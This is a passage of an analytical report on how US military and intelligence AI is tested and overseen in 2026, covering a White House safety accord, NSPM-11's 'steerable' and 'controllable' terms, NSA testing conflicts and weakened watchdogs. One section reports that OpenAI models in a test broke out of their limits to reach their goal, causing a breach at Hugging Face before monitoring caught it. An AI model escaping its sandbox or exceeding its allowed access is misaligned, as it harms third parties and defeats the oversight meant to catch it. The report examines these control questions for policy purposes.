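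The British institute, AISI, may not be able to make up the difference. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. AISI tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. A short delay while the United States secures its own systems seems reasonable, but a lasting one would deprive it of a capable second tester.

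### What does the September accord add?

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop them from hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

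The accord covers a company's models during both training and deployment, whoever the customer is, which the government's own rules mostly do not. Such an auditor at OpenAI in July might have noticed that the test environment was less isolated than the company believed. That would have depended on how closely the auditor looked, and the signatories plan to set the standards themselves.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and companies will "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by then. The White House did not announce any reports to the government.

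Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". It might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it could more easily pursue a company that publicly promised an audit but never arranged one.

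The same task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Theft of model weights could come under cybersecurity or model control, but it is not a separate topic.

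### Do "steerable" and "controllable" mean safe or obedient?

NSPM-11 requires agencies to adopt AI that is "steerable" and "controllable", terms also common in AI safety research. Agencies must operate these systems lawfully, but the memorandum does not specify who sets the systems' objectives.

The Hugging Face breach shows why steerability is not enough. By OpenAI's account, its models were pursuing the goal of their test, so they were arguably following their objective. But they broke out of their limits to reach it, and Trump's definition of steerability does not expressly include respecting limits.

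Controllability comes closer to a safety requirement, because people must be able to monitor and correct the system. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible, which suggests OpenAI's monitoring was too weak or too slow. An agency that took controllability seriously would want proof that its staff could notice and stop an agent in minutes. In the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, Congress also told the AI Futures Steering Committee to consider controls for overriding AI.

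Steerability and controllability don't help much when the danger comes from the user. Suppose a disgruntled scientist at a military laboratory asks a model to help make a virus more contagious. A perfectly steerable model with no built-in refusals would help, and it would be controllable as long as somebody could read the logs and cut off access afterwards. The safest response would be to refuse. An agency could make refusal one of the objectives, but NSPM-11 does not require that. The D.C. Circuit's view that a vendor "manipulates" a model by training it not to do certain tasks also gives vendors a reason to remove refusals from their government versions.

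Obedience also has safety value, however. A model that overrode a commander because of values it learned in training could be dangerous even if those values were good, since officers could not predict when it would do so. Trump also tied the policy to the chain of command, which he defined as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", and the scientist is acting outside it. But Trump did not require systems to check whether a user has authority for a request, and that check would protect better against a rogue insider than steerability does.

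### The best testers, or interested customers?

The argument for leaving dangerous-capability tests to security agencies is that they have the expertise. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff can tell a model that only imitates a hacker from one that could break into a well-defended system. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories know which details about a nuclear bomb matter, and a public test would have to reveal them. According to the Associated Press, some people also think moving AI safety officials closer to the president could bring them more prominence and money.

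The objection is that these agencies also want to use the models. According to Fudan's analysis, which cites Breaking Defense, the NSA continued to use Mythos Preview even after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's newer models. The analysis explains that Commerce worried about the technology leaking abroad, while the NSA valued its ability to find vulnerabilities. A high score on a hacking test is therefore evidence both that a model is dangerous in other people's hands and that it would be useful to the NSA.

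Early access makes the conflict worse, because an agency that spends 30 days with a model nobody else has could report the flaws it finds so that companies can fix them, or keep some for spying. The June order makes access subject to "use" requirements, which might rule out keeping flaws for spying, but the terms are secret.

No public evidence shows that the NSA has skewed a test result, though secrecy makes such evidence unlikely to surface. Being a customer can also improve an agency's tests, because an agency that will depend on a model has good reason to find out where it fails. But it has much less reason to ask whether the public would be better off if nobody had the model.

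The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and expert staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Security agencies would still make the final decision.

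This would probably catch technical mistakes with a modest delay. It would do less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the Pentagon pays these centres and they would be checking the work of a Pentagon agency.

CAISSI would be a better choice for that purpose, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and does not use models to gather intelligence or fight wars. The NSA could run the classified tests while CAISSI staff with security clearances reviewed the results and published a short unclassified finding for each model. The centre would need a permanent director, much more money and more distance from the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

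## Who checks that the rules are kept?

The officials who apply the rules on military and intelligence AI are usually also the first to judge whether they have followed them. There are six other kinds of overseer, and most were weaker in late 2026 than two years earlier.

| Overseer | Works for | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational testing office | The defence secretary, with direct reports to Congress | Approves test plans for the largest weapons programmes | Covers few small or fast-track programmes |
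| Inspectors general | The head of the department, with reports to Congress | Legal right to see records and question staff | Can only recommend |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Access to secret counterterrorism programmes | Can only advise, and only on counterterrorism |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Public audits | Can only recommend |
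| Congressional committees | Congress | Can hold back money and summon witnesses | Need a majority willing to act |
| Federal courts | Nobody; judges serve for life | Can order an agency to stop | Somebody with a right to sue must bring a case |

### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The military services test their own weapons, and the office checks whether those tests are realistic and tells Congress how the weapons performed.

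On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop "non-statutory" work and keep only 30 civilian posts, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) counts 94 staff, including troops, and a target of 46. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats put the reduction at about 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget in a letter to Hegseth released by her office (2026). The office has since regained some civilian posts and had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

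The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because tests finished and programmes were cancelled. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, or programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. This gap matters when reviewing autonomous weapons because jamming is one of the main ways an enemy could disrupt them.

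Even at full strength, the office would miss much of the military's AI. It must approve test plans for programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. A $50 million targeting aid would fall far below both thresholds, even if it informed many air strikes. The office can add other programmes to its list, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. Its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that Congress requires.

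Hegseth said the cut would save $300 million a year. Unnamed sources told Defense News that Pentagon leaders were also frustrated because the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Hegseth has been open about the general trade-off, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, but a smaller office is also less likely to find them.

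The public can now see less of the office's work. The office finished its fiscal 2025 report in March 2026, but by the end of July it had removed all its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that readers now need a Pentagon-issued card to see them. A defence official said the office removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine them into a profile of American weaknesses. The worry is plausible, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive when combined. But all the reports were unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress a version that anyone may read. The office could leave out the details that worry it and publish the rest.

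### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general audits the department and investigates misconduct. President Trump fired the previous one in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. Platte Moring, a former deputy general counsel at the Pentagon, took over that December.

In June 2026 his office began checking what the department had done about earlier findings on AI, as the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced. The office will also lead oversight of the war with Iran, according to Government Executive (2026).

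The Iran war may be the most important case yet for auditors of military AI. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through a targeting platform called Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data. Neither account establishes that AI picked the school. Moring's staff could demand the records and find out, but they could also classify the answer, as the inspectors general did in February with a joint evaluation of how one intelligence agency had adopted Maven.

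The military services have their own inspectors general, and in September 2025 Hegseth ordered an overhaul of how they handle complaints. He said the system had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations* (Nieberg, 2025) reports that officials must now aim to decide within seven days whether a complaint is credible enough to investigate. Hegseth also told the services to explore using AI to sort complaints.

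Quick screening may spare officers from frivolous cases, but it works poorly for complaints about AI. If an analyst reported that a model kept flagging the wrong people, checking the claim could take weeks of testing. Current and former officials said in Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) that wrongdoing might go unreported, and Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) found that lawmakers of both parties shared the concern about whistleblowers.

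### The privacy board and the GAO

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Faiza Patel had suggested as a model for outside review, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. Unless enough new members have since taken office, the board cannot issue a report in its own name.

Even with every seat filled, the board would have narrow authority. Congress gave it authority over counterterrorism, not war in general, so it could examine a model that suggested names for a terrorist watchlist but probably not software that ranked Iranian missile sites.

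The GAO is in better condition, since it works for Congress and Hegseth cannot cut its staff. It has published the most useful public work on the Pentagon's AI. But the administration has been hostile to it. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that OMB director Russell Vought said the GAO "shouldn't exist" and later told agencies that its views were "not binding". Its views are indeed not binding, so its influence depends on agencies taking its advice or on Congress forcing them to.

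Agencies often don't follow the GAO's recommendations. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations about the Pentagon's rules for testing weapons, and by August the department had addressed none of them, according to Warren's letter. The Pentagon did accept the GAO's two recommendations of October 2026, to give the responsible-AI council a charter and to fix the staff shortage. But officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised, Military Times reported.

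### Congressional committees

The defence committees receive most of the reports Congress has ordered on autonomous weapons and control the Pentagon's budget. An autumn 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that Republican leaders have largely accepted the Pentagon's growing power because they fear the president's influence over primary elections.

Republicans have sometimes complained about what the Pentagon tells Congress. In September, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a classified briefing that Congress had required on the National Defense Strategy. "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report," said Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, in Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Another Republican, Jim Banks, called the briefing substantive and said it had answered all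 his questions.

Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He also wants to examine contracts with private companies, which could include AI vendors. His committee could ask for the Pentagon's reports on autonomous weapons and press the department to publish a version of them.

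### Courts, and the clause that keeps most people out

Presidents usually end a memorandum with a paragraph saying that it creates no right or benefit anyone can enforce against the government. Biden's NSM-25 and Trump's NSPM-11 both include this clause. If an agency violates such a memorandum, the people it harms cannot ask a court to enforce the terms.

If an intelligence office used a model to track someone because of a speech they gave, without approval from an official with authority, it would violate NSPM-11. The speaker could not sue over that violation but could still sue under the First or Fourth Amendment, because a presidential memorandum cannot cancel constitutional rights. The clause therefore matters most where the memorandum requires more than the law does.

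Even a constitutional claim would be hard to bring, since the person suing would first need evidence of the surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence law because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to. Suits over military strikes are also hard to bring. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a suit by the owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it considered the choice of military targets a question for the president.

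Anthropic got further because it knew exactly what the government had done to it and had statutes to rely on. Its two cases produced one victory and one defeat, and revealed more about the Pentagon's dealings with an AI company than any audit has. But the courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither had to decide whether the military was using AI properly.

### What the public record shows

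There is no public record of any weapon passing or failing the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon issued the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that the Pentagon repeatedly refused to comment on any particular weapon in 2023. That August, however, one senior official said, "We have started that process," which suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then.

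The 2019 answer has two possible explanations. The services may not have tried to build a weapon that needed approval, perhaps because the reviews put them off, which would mean that the directive worked as a deterrent. Or they may have decided that everything they built was exempt, which might mean that nobody applied the directive properly. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without a list of the exemptions that the services claimed.

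Public information about waivers is just as limited. Since the end of 2025 the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees whenever it waives the directive, but no such notice seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that there have been no waivers, because the committees don't have to publish the notices.

Audits of military AI have mostly found poor administration:

- In 2022, the inspector general found that officials had monitored the contracts for Project Maven properly but had not written down how they did it, according to MeriTalk's *DoD IG*.
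- The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) work on AI policy found that a directive setting out the office's duties, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials said the delay had caused confusion about who was responsible for what.
- An audit in May 2026 found that the same office had not put in place several required controls on data entering Advana, the department's main data platform, MeriTalk reported.
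- In the GAO's survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, according to KJZZ.

The last finding is partly good news, because a team that has identified a risk can address it. The Advana finding is more worrying than it sounds, because a model that draws on faulty records will repeat their mistakes. None of these audits, at least in public, measured how often a targeting system was wrong or whether commanders followed the rules when using it.

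### Does the administration accept limits from Congress?

According to War on the Rocks, the administration has responded to some provisions of the 2026 NDAA by claiming that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power, and has refused to follow others. In his half of a joint assessment of NSPM-11 with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz mentioned growing concern that parts of the administration "might not feel bound by the rules that Congress sets".

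The testing office is the clearest example close to AI. Section 904 of the 2026 act requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its job. In its next request, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Appropriators also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. Another law bars Hegseth from reducing the civilian workforce without analysing the effects. After the Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, the GAO found that it had no plan to review the effects.

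These cases look more like neglect than a constitutional objection. Presidents of both parties have objected that parts of defence acts intrude on their role as commander in chief, and the objection is strongest when Congress tries to direct a particular operation. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. A law requiring two reviews before the Pentagon fields a weapon would be mostly a rule about equipment. Senator Schiff's proposal to stop jammed weapons from choosing new targets comes closer to directing how commanders fight, so a president would have a somewhat better argument against it.

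Courts can enforce a law against the executive when an injured party sues. In California, Judge Lin enforced a statute against Hegseth by blocking his designation of Anthropic after the company sued. Nobody has a comparable injury to sue over when the Pentagon sends a report late or skips a review of a drone, so Congress has to respond with its own powers over money, investigations and impeachment. War on the Rocks argues that this is the case whenever the executive ignores a law, which is a little too pessimistic given Judge Lin's ruling.

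Congress could make a weapons rule harder to ignore by attaching it to spending, for example by barring the use of funds to field an autonomous weapon that has not passed both reviews. Federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Prosecutions almost never happen, but a contracting officer would probably take the threat of these penalties more seriously than an overdue report.

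### How do internal rules compare with a civilian regulator?

No federal agency regulates AI in general, so the fairest comparison is with a regulator of some other risky product, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA oversees medical devices, including some that use AI. A company usually needs the FDA's permission before selling software that reads chest X-rays.

| | Military and intelligence AI rules | FDA rules for medical devices |
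|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reviewers work for the department that wants the system | Reviewers neither make nor use the devices, though the president can replace their chief |
| Publication | No public list of reviewed weapons; test reports are offline | Public records of approvals and of reported faults |
| Penalties | Discipline for staff; a vendor can lose its contract | Seizures, court orders and prosecutions |
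| Appeal | Staff can appeal up the chain of command; people harmed have no route under the rules | Companies can appeal within the agency and then in court |
| Durability | The president or the secretary can cancel most of them by signature | Congress must change the law, and the agency must usually consult the public before changing its regulations |

The military rules do worse on all five points, though the gap matters more on some than on others. It is widest on publication, where the Pentagon now withholds even the reports it wrote for the public, although it could not publish every weapons test. The difference in independence is more one of degree, because the FDA also answers to the president, and the senior weapons reviews involve three officials with different jobs, any one of whom can refuse approval.

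The FDA's penalties would not work well on the military. Fining the Army would only move public money from one account to another. The closest equivalent would be an order to stop using a system until somebody fixed it, and letting an outside body give that order in wartime would raise hard questions about command. A right of appeal for civilians abroad would also be difficult to run. Durability would be the easiest of the five to improve, since Congress could write the main rules into law without creating a new agency.

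### The case for self-governance

The best argument for leaving the military to check itself is that it suffers when its weapons fail. Soldiers whose drone attacks the wrong vehicle may have given away their position or hit their own side. A company selling software to strangers lacks that incentive. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes to Directive 3000.09 did not worry him much, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Troops also act as a check, since operators tend to bypass systems they do not trust.

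This works best for failures that the operator can see. Operators will soon stop wanting a drone that crashes whenever the enemy jams it. A targeting aid that confuses a school with a barracks might stay popular, because the people it harms are not the ones using it, and the planners may never learn of the mistake. Language models make this problem worse by presenting doubtful recommendations fluently and with exact coordinates, which encourages people to accept them.

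The people who decide to buy a weapon are rarely the ones who suffer if it is bad. Congress gave the testing office responsibility for live-fire tests in the 1980s after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how well the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, had performed. The officials in charge of the programme had reasons to want good results, even though the safety of the soldiers who would ride in the Bradley depended on honest tests.

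Secrecy is the other main argument against outside inspection. Few outsiders can legally see how an intelligence agency uses a model, and fewer would understand it. But this excludes overseers less than the general public, because GAO auditors, inspectors general and committee staff can hold security clearances. Nuclear weapons are at least as secret as AI, and they have had an outside safety board since 1988. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines the sites where the Energy Department makes and handles the weapons, and publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in public. The board cannot order a site to close, but it shows that outsiders can inspect secret military work without publishing the secrets.

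### The case against it

The strongest objection is that the people who write the rules can also exempt themselves or cancel the rules, and much of the record supports this. Trump repealed the 2024 framework's nine prohibitions in one sentence, Homeland Security's AI chief can now waive the department's own bans, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can set aside any requirement not in a statute.

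Directive 3000.09 is the best evidence that officials don't always drop inconvenient rules. It has lasted since 2012 under presidents of both parties, and the 2023 revision kept its two senior reviews. But it may have survived partly because it was rarely inconvenient, at least until 2019, by which point no weapon had needed a review. The military's current push for autonomous weapons will be a much harder test.

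The objection also applies to the overseers. Hegseth used a memorandum to cut the testing office to a fraction of its size, although Congress had created the office by law and made its director independent. He could not have done that to the GAO or the courts. A rule-maker who controls an overseer's staffing can escape scrutiny without a waiver, even unintentionally, because an understaffed office will miss things.

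None of this shows that officials have abused the weapons reviews. Because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot check for abuse, and the Pentagon cannot get credit if it has applied them strictly. The department could publish how many weapons it approved, refused and exempted each year, and how many waivers it granted, without naming any weapon. The 2024 framework already required departments to publish a yearly count of waivers for their riskiest uses of AI.
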